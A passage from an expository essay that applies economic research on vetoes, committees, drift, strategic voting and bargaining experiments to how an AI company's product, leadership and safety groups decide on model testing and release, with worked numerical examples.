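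The clause works only if the rule it restores is reasonable. If all testing requirements lapsed after three months, the safety group would have even more reason to refuse. A fixed default can also become outdated when circumstances change permanently, and Dziuda and Loeper found cases in which letting the latest agreement stand worked slightly better. The default could instead vary with circumstances. Sweden and France link pensions to life expectancy, and a company could link the length of testing to a measure of what its models can do. The groups may still fight over the clause itself, since each has its own preferred permanent default.

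The problem doesn't arise if one person decides alone, because that person can always reverse the decision later. In the example, a chief executive who shared leadership's preferences would cut testing to four weeks during the emergency and set it at five afterwards. That is a week less than the safety group had before, so if the group has a veto, it should insist on a written expiry date.

### How a rule loses its effect

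Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, quote a definition of drift by the political scientists Hacker and Pierson. Under this definition, policymakers know that a policy's effects have changed and that alternatives exist, but fail to update it because of pressure from intense minorities or because someone exploits a veto. For example, an American tax provision meant to encourage investment in real estate later let managers of private equity and venture capital funds pay a lower tax rate on their fees, even though the provision itself had not changed.

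The six-week testing rule could drift in the same way. Suppose six weeks of testing give six units of protection for the current model, but one unit less with each new generation because newer models can do more. The groups' ideals are still two, five and nine, now measured in units of protection. As protection falls from six to two over four generations, the product group blocks every correction, because each loss brings protection closer to its ideal.

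After the fifth generation, protection is down to one, and even the product group wants more. But its ideal is two, so it will reject anything above three, which would be further from that ideal than the current level. The groups can therefore agree only on a level between one and three. Even if the safety group writes the proposal, it recovers only half of the original protection, and two generations later protection is back to one.

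This calculation assumes that the product group cares about protection. If the group cares only about the launch date, it gains nothing from drift, since the test still takes six weeks, but it will keep refusing longer tests even when protection has fallen to zero. The argument also depends on the product group's veto. A chief executive who decided alone and wanted five units of protection could restore them with each new model, so the rule would drift only if the chief executive didn't notice the loss or didn't mind it.

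Callander and Krehbiel studied how players who cannot agree on a new policy might still prevent drift. Their model has two periods, and between them an outside event shifts the policy's effect up or down by a known amount, with equal probability. Each player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy's effect and that player's ideal, so the players particularly dislike large swings. They would all gain from promising to readjust the policy after the event, but whichever side the event favoured would break the promise and veto the adjustment.

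The players can solve this by delegating the policy to an agency that can adjust it in each period. The vetoes that kept the players from adjusting the policy themselves also keep them from taking the agency's power back. If the protection from the six-week rule might rise or fall by three units, the product and safety groups would both delegate the rule to a testing team whose ideal was between about 5.3 and 6.5 units. Leadership would agree too, because its ideal lies between those two groups' ideals.

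The direction of drift matters, however. If everyone knows the rule will weaken by three units, the acceptable range for the team's ideal falls to between about 4.3 and 4.9. The product group will not give up the weakening it expects without getting something in return, so the deal that stops the drift includes part of that weakening. Delegation is also less secure in a company, where the chief executive can usually take it back.

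Groups that cannot agree to correct a change that benefits one side may still agree to correct one that hurts everyone. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) calls the first kind of change drift and the second decay. When inflation erodes a minimum wage, employers gain what workers lose, so their representatives cannot agree on a correction. When cars became common in the early twentieth century, old traffic rules led to many deaths that nobody wanted, and legislators rewrote the rules. The new rules still favoured drivers over pedestrians because drivers had more political power.

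Decay can therefore break a stalemate, but it strengthens whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the rule requires six weeks of testing, and the testing software no longer works properly with new models. Every group dislikes this as much as it would dislike having the testing period move one week further from its ideal. The product group proposes to repair the software and cut testing to five weeks. The safety group agrees because the repair makes up for the lost week. After three more breakdowns and repairs on similar terms, testing is down to the two weeks the product group wanted.

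In Callander and Martin's basic model, repeated repairs to a decaying policy move it steadily towards the agenda setter's ideal, although everyone can see where it is heading. Repairs are slower if one side learns of the decay before the others, because players then reject some deals. The damage from these delays accumulates most when the decay is gradual, whereas a sudden crisis brings a prompt response. A safety group that runs all the tests itself may be the side that learns first, since it will notice long before anyone else that the tests are becoming less reliable.

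### Committees that learn by trying

Groups often cannot know whether a change will suit them until they try it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) models how a committee decides whether to start such a trial and when to stop it. The committee chooses between a safe option, which gives every member the same known benefit, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. Each member's outcome under the risky option is independent of the others', and members learn their own only while the committee is using it. They vote continually on whether to continue.

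Sharing control over a trial creates two dangers for each member. A member who loses from the change can be stuck with it if enough others gain and vote to make it permanent, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. In what he calls winner frustration, too few members gain, and the rest end the trial despite the benefit to those who do. Someone deciding alone would face neither danger, so they would try the risky option in some cases where a committee voting by majority would not.

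A simplified example shows the effect of the voting rule. The company's three groups are considering a new testing method that all of them would have to use. The present method is worth 10 to each group. The new one has an independent 30% chance of suiting each group, and would be worth 12 to a group it suits and nothing to the others. A short, free trial would reveal which groups it suits, and the three would then vote on which method to use permanently.

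| Rule after the trial | Chance that the new method stays | Average value of the trial to a group |
|---|---|---|
| The group decides for itself alone | 30% | 10.6 |
| Any two groups can keep the new method | 21.6% | 9.7 |
| All three must agree to keep it | 2.7% | 10.1 |
| All three must agree to drop it | 65.7% | 7.0 |

Without a trial, each group gets 10. Under majority rule, all three would vote against a free trial, because each fears that the other two will impose the new method on it. If keeping the method requires unanimity, no group can be forced to keep it, so all three vote for the trial, but the method is then unlikely to survive. If dropping the method requires unanimity, the trial is least attractive, because one satisfied group can impose the method on the other two.

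Unanimity is not always better than majority rule. If the new method were worth 18 to a group it suited, two satisfied groups would together gain 16 while the third lost 10, yet the third could still block the method. Groups also usually need time to learn whether a method suits them, and a member who expects a later veto has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a trial. Strulovici describes a three-person committee in which one member is already known to benefit and the possible gains are very large compared with the safe option. The two undecided members give up on the trial sooner under unanimity than under majority rule.

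He also shows that a voting threshold that rises over time can produce the best result for the group as a whole. A few votes are enough to continue at first, but the committee needs more later, because by then a worthwhile reform should have produced more winners. The members must commit to this schedule at the start. *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a simple version of the problem, gives a reason for caution about such designs. It found that simple majority voting did better than the theoretically best rule, which allowed no votes during the trial.

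These results apply to trials in which any news that arrives is good. If the news is of accidents, the committee may stop too early or too late. Members who have not yet been hurt have little reason to count the losses of those who have, and may keep the trial going after its total harm exceeds its benefit. A company that releases a model and then watches for serious failures is closer to the accident case.

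The voters in Strulovici's model care only about their own results and cannot compensate one another. A chief executive who weighs the gains and losses of all three groups is more like the social planner that Strulovici compares with the committee, and would run the free trial of the testing method. The executive could also win the groups over by promising extra staff to any group the method did not suit, if the groups believed the promise.

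## Whether more vetoes prevent more mistakes

The groups in the earlier examples disagree because they want different things. Groups that share a goal can also disagree, because each judges imperfectly. Suppose product, leadership and safety all want to release safe AI models and hold back unsafe ones, but any of them may misread the evidence. A veto then lets one group catch another's error, but it also lets a mistaken group block the release of a safe model.

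### False approvals and false refusals

A false approval releases an unsafe model, and a false refusal holds back a safe one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can approve it. Their 1988 article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees that can require any number of approvals.

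Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently. Each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, a safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

| Approvals needed | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 48.8% |

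If at least *k* of *n* reviewers must approve, and each approves independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to *n*. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*.

Requiring more approvals always reduces false approvals and increases false refusals, so the best rule depends on how common and how harmful each error is. If 10 of every 100 models are unsafe, requiring three approvals instead of two would stop about one more unsafe release and about 22 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does at least 23 times as much harm as a safe release does good.

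Sah and Stiglitz combine these considerations in one number, β. It is the share of projects that are unsafe times the harm each would do, divided by the share that are safe times the benefit of each. In the example, two approvals are best if β is between 0.07 and about 2.5, and three are best if it is between about 2.5 and 91. If β is above 91, even three approvals are too little evidence to justify a release, and the company should release nothing. The next table converts these values into harm ratios, meaning the harm of an unsafe release divided by the benefit of a safe one.

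| Share of models that are unsafe | Two approvals beat one above | Three beat two above | Releasing nothing is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 251 | 9,021 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 23 | 820 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 2.5 | 91 |

A company that fears a catastrophe can therefore justify requiring unanimity even if nearly all its models are safe. Unanimity will probably do a company more harm than good if the worst outcome it fears is an embarrassing answer.

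### What one more veto adds

When every reviewer has a veto, each added reviewer blocks safe models at the same rate as the last but has fewer unsafe models left to catch. If 10% of models are unsafe, a second veto is worthwhile if the harm ratio is above 5, a third if it is above 23 and a fourth if it is above 103. Each threshold is 4.5 times the one before because a reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one.

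Adding reviewers can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections if the company doesn't give each reviewer a veto. If four of five reviewers must approve, 91.9% of safe models and 0.7% of unsafe ones pass. Both figures are better than when three reviewers must all agree, although the company pays for two more reviews. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best number of approvals to require rises by less than one for each member added to the committee. If reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the committee should require about one more approval for every two members it adds.

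The company can also save effort by having the reviewers work in sequence and stop at the first refusal. An unsafe model then needs 1.24 reviews on average and a safe one 2.71, instead of three each. The pass rates stay the same, but Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in sequence can take longer than reviewing all at once.

A refusal also does less damage if the company can try again. If three new reviewers examine every model that the first three refused, and all three must approve it, 92.7% of safe models eventually pass and only 1.6% of unsafe ones do. But the new reviewers have to judge independently of the first three. If they run the same tests, they will probably make the same mistakes.

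All these checks are weaker when reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the three original reviewers use the same test report and reach the same verdict. The share of unsafe models that pass under unanimity then rises from 0.8% to 2.7%. If they share a report half the time, it rises to 10.4%. If they always do, 20% of unsafe models pass under any voting rule, the same as with a single reviewer. A company with three vetoes but one set of test results may therefore have much less protection than it thinks. It could gain more from adding a second, separately designed test than from adding a fourth veto.

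### Reviewers who discount their own evidence

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote according to the evidence they see. Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers would rather follow their evidence than vote against it, provided they approve good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. But their analysis of reviewers who choose how to vote did not include the option of ignoring the evidence and voting the same way every time.

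Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, examined jurors who think strategically about when their votes matter. If a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. Those votes are evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others are probably right and vote to convict too.

The same can happen in a company. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe and the harm ratio is 10, so a release is worthwhile only if the model is at least 91% likely to be safe. One of the three reviewers sees a warning sign. Based on that sign alone, the model is 53% likely to be safe, so the reviewer would refuse. But the refusal changes the outcome only if the other two approve. If they are voting on their own evidence, their approval raises the chance that the model is safe to 96%, so the reviewer does better to approve.

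If everyone always reasoned this way, the approvals would carry no information, so nobody should rely on them. In the balanced solution, where all reviewers behave alike, each of the three still approves 13% of the time after seeing a warning. With more reviewers, each ignores warnings more often.

| Reviewers, all with vetoes | Safe models that pass if all vote on their evidence | Unsafe models that pass if all vote on their evidence | Safe models that pass if all vote strategically | Unsafe models that pass if all vote strategically |
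|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.8% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 0.006% | 74.4% | 5.4% |
| 12 | 28.2% | under 0.001% | 73.7% | 6.8% |

When reviewers vote strategically, going from three vetoes to six makes them more likely both to approve bad proposals and to block good ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned of the same pattern in juries. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), volunteers often voted against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous.

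The strategic reviewers are correcting a rule that is too strict for the stakes, so with three of them the company does slightly better than if they voted on their evidence. It would do better still if it required only two approvals, and each reviewer would then have good reason to vote on the evidence. If the harm ratio were above 23, a reviewer who saw a warning would refuse even after learning that the other two approved, and the three vetoes would work as intended. With a fourth veto, the ratio would have to be above 103. In this example, reviewers start to discount warnings when the ratio falls below the threshold, which is also where the last veto stops being worth having.

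The argument also assumes that people vote without talking first. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with models that allow discussion or a mistrial. An earlier working paper of the same title finds that jurors in such models vote sincerely under general conditions, and that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

Discussion helps because people who want the same thing have no reason to hide what they know. If the three reviewers in the example compare notes and find one warning, they will agree that the model is 96% likely to be safe and release it. If they find two warnings, the chance that it is safe is 39% and they will refuse. Each still has a veto, but the results are the same as if the company required two approvals.

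The possibility of a mistrial helps because a lone refusal then sends the model back for another test instead of settling the case, so the reviewer who saw the warning gives up less by refusing. In the example, refusing is better than approving if a conclusive test costs less than about 42% of the benefit of a safe release.

Discussion is less reliable when the groups weigh harm differently. Suppose the product group's harm ratio is 10, the safety group's is 30, and only the product group's reviewer has seen a warning. If the reviewer reveals it, the safety group will veto a release that the product group still considers worthwhile, so the reviewer is tempted to keep quiet. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. A company could reduce the temptation by having every group submit its test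 results before learning what the others found.

### The most optimistic and the most cautious

Among separate organisations, any one approval is often enough by default, although that rule seems reckless within a company. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. They use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the result that such agents will take the step more often than they should, even if all of them care only about the common good, because only one has to overestimate its value.

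Suppose five laboratories have each discovered the same technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. The true value of publication is −1, and each laboratory's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Any one laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them thinks so, and publishes, is 58%.

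Bostrom and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when any one agent can spoil an initiative. If the technique's true value is +1 and publication needs the consent of all five laboratories, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is also 58%. The most cautious laboratory decides the outcome in this case, rather than the most optimistic one as in the previous case. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistake would be about 3% in both cases.

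*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. By the same logic, people about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted, and people about to block something should ask why everyone else approves. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage unilateral action.

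*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their model shows that people will act too often, but not that the extra actions do more harm than good. If most controversial initiatives turn out well, β is low, and letting any one person go ahead may be the best rule. That rule is harder to defend when a single mistake could do enormous and irreversible harm.

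Like the strategic juror, a safety group that drops its objection because everyone else approves prevents some false refusals but lets through some false approvals. If the group instead tells the others what it found, they can reconsider too.

### Objectors who stay silent

Vetoes may not show how many people object to a proposal. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, study decisions by consensus, in which a proposal passes unless someone vetoes it. In one extension of their model, each objector loses *g* if the proposal passes and loses *c* by vetoing it in public. The second loss might be lost goodwill or a reputation for being difficult. If *π* is the chance that everyone else stays silent, a veto saves the objector *πg* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *π* is greater than *c*/*g*.

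Suppose four people on a release committee object to a launch. Each would lose 10 if it went ahead and 2 by vetoing it, and they all know this about one another. Van Elteren and Kleshnina prove that exactly one of them will veto, as long as nobody chooses at random. If nobody vetoed, any objector could lose 2 instead of 10 by vetoing. If two vetoed, either could avoid losing 2 by withdrawing, since the other's veto would still stop the launch. If only one vetoes, that person won't withdraw, because they would then lose 10 instead of 2, and the other three have no reason to join in. The minutes would therefore list only one of the four objectors.

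Leadership could easily misread a record that shows only one veto. It might persuade or replace the person who vetoed, then face a new veto from someone who had seemed content. It might also decide that one person shouldn't be able to stop a launch, and abolish the veto without learning that most of a seven-person committee opposed the launch.

The result assumes that the objectors know one another's views and can settle on who will act. If they can't, each may hope that another will veto, a problem economists call the volunteer's dilemma. When all the objectors in the example choose independently and in the same way, the chance that nobody vetoes is 4% with two objectors and 12% with four. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but usually not the prediction that the group as a whole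 is less likely to act.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina confine the result to people who care only about the outcome. In their main model, members can also gain from taking a stand, even if someone else has already blocked the proposal. A member may therefore veto a proposal it would otherwise have accepted, because it expects others to veto it anyway. If a veto is worth half as much to each member as a passed proposal, a member of a group of three will refrain from vetoing only if it thinks each of the others is at least 71% likely to refrain too. In a group of six, the figure is 87%. Adding members can therefore lead to more open vetoes when objecting brings credit, and to more hidden objections when objecting harms the objector.

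Silence is hard to interpret when a proposal passes, because those who said nothing may have liked it, disliked it mildly or feared the consequences of a veto. Van Elteren and Kleshnina suggest that a record would be more informative if it listed those who stood aside or included signed statements. But signing a statement could harm an objector as much as casting a veto, so a company might learn more by collecting opinions confidentially.

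### Veto holders who cannot judge the proposal

Some veto holders lack the time or expertise to evaluate the proposals they must approve. A reviewer who can't tell safe models from unsafe ones and approves half of each at random halves the number that pass, but leaves the proportion that are unsafe unchanged. Even an ill-informed veto holder, though, can influence which proposals people put forward. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses this effect and its downside.

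In their main example, a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and offers one of them. The responder can accept it or keep the status quo, which is worth zero to both. A policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder. The values of *x* are random and average 1, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. The responder can evaluate the offer only a quarter of the time. In a company, the proposer might be a product group with eight possible release plans, and the responder a safety group that can fully check one plan in four.

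The safety group must approve plans it can't check some of the time, but not always. If it approved them all, the product group would often offer its favourite plan, even if that plan harmed the safety group's interests. If it rejected them all, the product group would offer a plan that was good for both groups whenever it had one, and the safety group would be wrong to reject it. Ali and colleagues prove that there is essentially only one solution, in which the safety group approves 17% of the plans it can't check. That rate is just low enough to deter the product group from cherry-picking unless its favourite plan is worth about three times as much to it as the best mutually beneficial one.

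In this solution, the product group offers a plan that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but the safety group accepts only 34% of offers. The plans the safety group can't check are worth nothing to it on average, so rejecting them isn't a mistake. As the number of possible plans grows, the share of offers that would benefit both sides approaches 100%, but the acceptance rate falls towards 25%, which means the safety group approves almost nothing it hasn't checked.

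Both groups would gain if the product group could commit to offering only plans that benefit both. The product group's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 1.47, and the safety group's from 0.10 to 0.53. Even picking one of the eight plans at random would be better for both groups than having no such commitment, with average payoffs of 0.90 for the product group and 1.03 for the safety group.

A more practical remedy is to help the safety group check more plans. In the example, both groups benefit until the safety group can check about two thirds of what it receives. The product group's plans get more scrutiny, but it still gains because the safety group becomes more willing to trust the plans it can't check. Ali and colleagues distinguish a review team that helps headquarters understand a proposal from a team that develops rival proposals. As Aghion and Tirole argued, the second kind of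 team can discourage people from looking for good ideas.

Requiring the product group to offer several plans can help or hurt. If the list must include a large share of the possible plans (more than about 37% in a version of the example with very many plans), the product group can't fill it with bad ones, and the safety group can safely pick at random. A short list lets the product group include one good plan for a safety group that can check, and bad ones for a safety group that can't. When the product group must offer two of its eight plans, acceptance falls from about a third to about a quarter.

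The example is extreme because it assumes that the safety group understands a plan either completely or not at all, and that the two groups deal with each other only once. A real safety group usually understands part of a plan, and a product group that expects to need approval again next month has reason to protect its reputation. Both should make unchecked plans easier to trust, but reputation helps only if the safety group eventually finds out which approved plans were bad.

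## What laboratory experiments on vetoes found

Most laboratory experiments on group bargaining use a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A small group of volunteers has a sum of money to divide. The computer picks one member to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If the proposal passes, the members keep their shares and the game ends. If it fails, the sum usually shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), most researchers describe the task in neutral words so that labels don't influence how people play.

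### Delay when everyone has a veto

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, and took away a tenth of the remaining money after each failed vote. Half of the students played under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 games in changing groups, and one game, picked at random, determined the payment.

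In theory, the first proposal always passes. A member who rejects it can expect, on average, a third of the remaining £18, so an offer of £6 is just enough to win that member's vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so offers one member £6 and keeps £14. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer each of the other two £6 and keeps £8.

The students were less greedy than this and slower to agree. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule but only 70% under unanimity. At those rates, a group would lose an average of about 26 pence to failed first votes under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity. But unanimity protected everyone, since almost all proposals gave each member at least 30% of the money. Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first game were equal splits. The students soon learned that they could leave someone out,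 and in the last ten games more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing.

Unanimity causes some extra delay because three people are harder to satisfy than two. But the students also voted differently when they had a veto. When offered about 30% of the money, they rejected 64% of offers under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. They accepted more generous offers equally often under both rules. Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave the objector out, whereas a member with a veto will always get another offer.

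That offer was not much better, though. In the 22 traceable cases under unanimity, the average rejected offer was 28%, and the next offer to the same person averaged 32%. If each figure is a share of the money left at the time, the objector's offer rose by 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76, after a delay that cost the group £2.

In a follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity was slower than majority rule in both small and large groups, but the gap was no wider in the large ones. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* gives a slightly different account of the version published in 2015, which compared groups of three and seven. In that account, larger group size caused delay only under majority rule. Neither account supports the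 idea that unanimity becomes especially slow as a group grows.

In these experiments, delay is always wasteful because the money only shrinks. If the sum can grow, majority rule can lead a group to settle too early, a result that *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* credits to Eraslan and Merlo. Suppose three groups can divide 12 today or 15 next month, and each expects to get 5 if they wait. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give 5 to one partner, keep 7 and leave the third group with nothing. The proposer gains, although the three groups together lose 3. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give 5 to each of the others and keep only 2, so it waits. A release decision can have the same structure if another month of testing would make the model more valuable to the company as a whole.

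### Talking before the vote

The Oxford students could not speak to one another. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes later work in which Agranov and Tergiman let volunteers exchange messages before the proposal. Under unanimity, members mostly wrote to the whole group, often about fairness, and then agreed much faster and on more equal terms. Miller and Vanberg had expected talking to add to the delay under this rule. Under majority rule, members mostly wrote in private about how little they would accept, and competed for a place in the winning coalition. This raised the proposer's share.

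Talking carried no penalty in those experiments. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (2020), each second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make an offer. If that happened, the members received fixed amounts that added up to less than the sum they were dividing. Groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and ended without a deal more often, especially when some members' fixed amounts were larger than others'. This experiment is closer to the situation of a company with a fixed launch date, whose groups can't discuss a release for as long as they like.

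The members also knew exactly what everyone stood to gain, unlike those in Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), *Legislative bargaining with private information*. In that experiment, a proposer tries to buy votes from two people, each of whom privately knows how much they will get if there is no deal. The proposer has two attempts, but the game may break down before the second. The proposer needs one of the two votes under majority rule and both under unanimity.

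A veto then creates a reason to refuse a good offer. Suppose the product group offers the safety group three extra testers in return for an earlier release. The safety group would settle for two, but the product group suspects that it may need six. If the safety group accepts, it gets one more tester than it needed. If it refuses and the product group decides to offer six, it gets four more than it needed, unless the talks collapse first. Refusing has the higher expected gain as long as the chance of collapse is below 75%. If the product group could get leadership's vote instead, the safety group could end up with nothing by refusing.

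Under unanimity, Piazolo and Vanberg's volunteers did refuse offers to avoid revealing how little they would accept, and they reached fewer agreements than volunteers under majority rule. Vetoes can therefore delay even a deal that both sides would accept. Behaviour under majority rule only partly matched the theory.

Side payments may reduce the delay. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a study in which Christiansen and colleagues had groups of three choose a policy by majority vote, with each member preferring a different one. First proposals passed much more often when the groups also had money to divide, and the members were generally better off in total.

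### When only one member has a veto

In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) gave a veto to one member of a three-person group. A proposal needed two votes, including the veto holder's. Sung (2007) explains in *Essays on veto bargaining games* that a failed vote destroyed half of the money in "urgent" committees and 5% of it in the others.

In theory, a veto is worth more when a failed vote destroys less of the money. Let *δ* be the fraction of the money that survives a failed vote, *V* the veto holder's expected share and *W* the expected share of each of the other two members, so *V* + 2*W* = 1. When the veto holder makes the proposal, it offers *δW* to one other member and keeps the rest. When another member makes the proposal, the veto holder receives *δV*. If all three are equally likely to propose, *V* = (1 − *δW*)/3 + 2*δV*/3, which gives *V* = (2 − *δ*)/(6 − 5*δ*).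 The veto holder can therefore expect 84% of the money if a failed vote destroys 5% of it, but only 43% if a failed vote destroys half.

The volunteers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but less extremely. Veto holders took larger shares than other proposers, but smaller shares than predicted. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise, and they accepted less when delay cost more. Committees with a veto holder also took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, most of the extra delay arose because members without a veto couldn't get their first proposals past the veto holder. A further test separated the veto from the right to propose and found that the veto was stronger.

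In those games, the group divides the money only once. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees whose last decision stays in force until they make a new one. The volunteers were 96 students in San Diego, in groups of three with one veto holder each. Each round, a group divided 60 tokens, worth $2. A new division needed the votes of the veto holder and at least one other member. Otherwise, the old division stayed in force and everyone was paid according to it. After each round, the game continued with a probability of one half in some sessions and three quarters in others.

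The veto holders' shares rose round by round. Once a veto holder had at least two thirds of the tokens, they still had at least two thirds in the next round at least 97% of the time. No other kind of division was nearly as stable. Divisions that gave every member at least a quarter survived 80% of the time in the longer games and 55% in the shorter ones.

Veto holders achieved this by making deals with the poorer of the other two members at the expense of the richer one. When a veto holder's proposal passed in the longer games, the veto holder gained about 8 tokens on average, the poorer member gained 9 and the richer one lost 17. Suppose the veto holder starts with 20 tokens and the others have 25 and 15. After one typical deal, the veto holder has 28 and the member who had 25 has 8. That member is now the poorer one and has good reason to accept the next deal, which takes 17 tokens from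 the member who started with 15. After three such deals, the veto holder has 43 tokens, and the others have 17 and almost none.

The group divided 60 tokens every round, so no money was lost and the veto changed only who received it. A company could see the same pattern if the product group had a veto over how to divide the company's computers and last quarter's division stood until the groups agreed on another. The safety and leadership groups could protect themselves by refusing to make separate deals with the product group. Some of Nunnari's volunteers may have done something similar, since equal divisions lasted longer than the theory predicts.

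Taking away the veto holder's right to make proposals might also help. Nunnari shows that, in a broad class of the model's solutions, a veto holder that can never propose keeps its original share but gains nothing. If it has even a small chance of proposing, it eventually takes everything. The experiment did not include a veto holder without proposal rights, so this result is still theoretical.

### Judging evidence together

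Other experiments give members a shared goal and different evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory that jurors with vetoes discount their own doubts. They used juries of three and six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and let some juries deliberate. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing an unsafe model.

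Under unanimity, jurors often voted against their own evidence, as theory predicted. But juries that needed unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries that decided by majority, although the theory predicted that they would convict more.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey could explain both results by assuming that people sometimes vote in error. If each of six jurors who mean to convict has a 5% chance of accidentally voting to acquit, at least one will do so 26% of the time, and under unanimity a single vote is enough to acquit. Under majority rule, one mistaken vote seldom changes the verdict. Under unanimity, accidental votes therefore protect the innocent but also free some of the guilty. For a company, the result weakens the argument that extra vetoes let more unsafe models through, but not the complaint that they hold back safe ones.

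Discussion makes the voting rule less important. Goeree and Yariv (2011) found in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* that different rules led to different results when groups could not talk, and that talking greatly reduced those differences. Puca, Saral and Sepe, in *The Value of Consensus*, found the same for simple majority and two forms of unanimity when talking was free. In their experiment, groups of five had to work out which of two boxes of coloured balls matched a hidden one, and each member had seen only part of the evidence.

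People in these experiments were also more honest than a selfish player would be. The volunteers in *Why Do Committees Work?* received private evidence, sent each other one of two possible messages and then voted. They told the truth under both majority rule and unanimity, and they made better decisions than the theory predicted, even when the theory allowed for a dislike of lying. This is encouraging for a company whose groups all want to avoid releasing an unsafe model, but it is weaker evidence about one whose product group would lose a bonus by revealing a warning.

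*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people on juries behaved quite differently when they voted in turn than when they all voted at once, although in theory the order of voting should not matter. Companies often collect approvals one after another, so the last group to sign a release form knows what the others decided. If the safety group signs last, it is under more pressure than if all three groups submitted their answers together.

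### Majority rule with an explicit veto

Under unanimity, a reviewer with a slight doubt casts the same vote as one with proof of a dangerous fault. A company could instead let a majority decide and give each reviewer a separate veto for serious objections. A reviewer with a slight doubt could then vote no without stopping the release.

The table uses the three reviewers from the earlier example, each of whom approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. It also assumes that half of the unsafe models have a fault that one of the reviewers is certain to recognise, and that this reviewer then votes no or, if the rule allows it, uses a veto. The last column counts each safe release as a gain of 1 and each unsafe one as a loss of 10, for 1,000 models of which 100 are unsafe.

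| Rule | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 0.4% | 652 |
| Any two must approve | 97.2% | 7.2% | 803 |
| Any two must approve and nobody may veto | 97.2% | 5.2% | 823 |

The combined rule does best here because, like majority rule, it tolerates small doubts, but it still stops a model when one reviewer is sure it is unsafe. Unanimity would be better if an unsafe release did more than about 46 times as much harm as a safe one did good. The combined rule also loses its advantage if reviewers veto over every doubt, because it then works exactly like unanimity.

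Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared unanimity with majority rule plus a veto, using volunteers who each had part of the evidence. As theory predicts, majority rule with a veto did better. Most of the volunteers' behaviour fitted strategic voting, but some of it made sense only if others simply voted as their own evidence suggested. Bouton and colleagues reasoned that such people might respond to the wording of the options, and a further test strongly supported this. A company that adopted majority rule with a veto would therefore need to design its release form carefully. If the form shows "approve" and "veto" prominently but puts an ordinary "no" in small print, reviewers may use the veto far more often than the company intended.

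### Vetoes caused by the proposal

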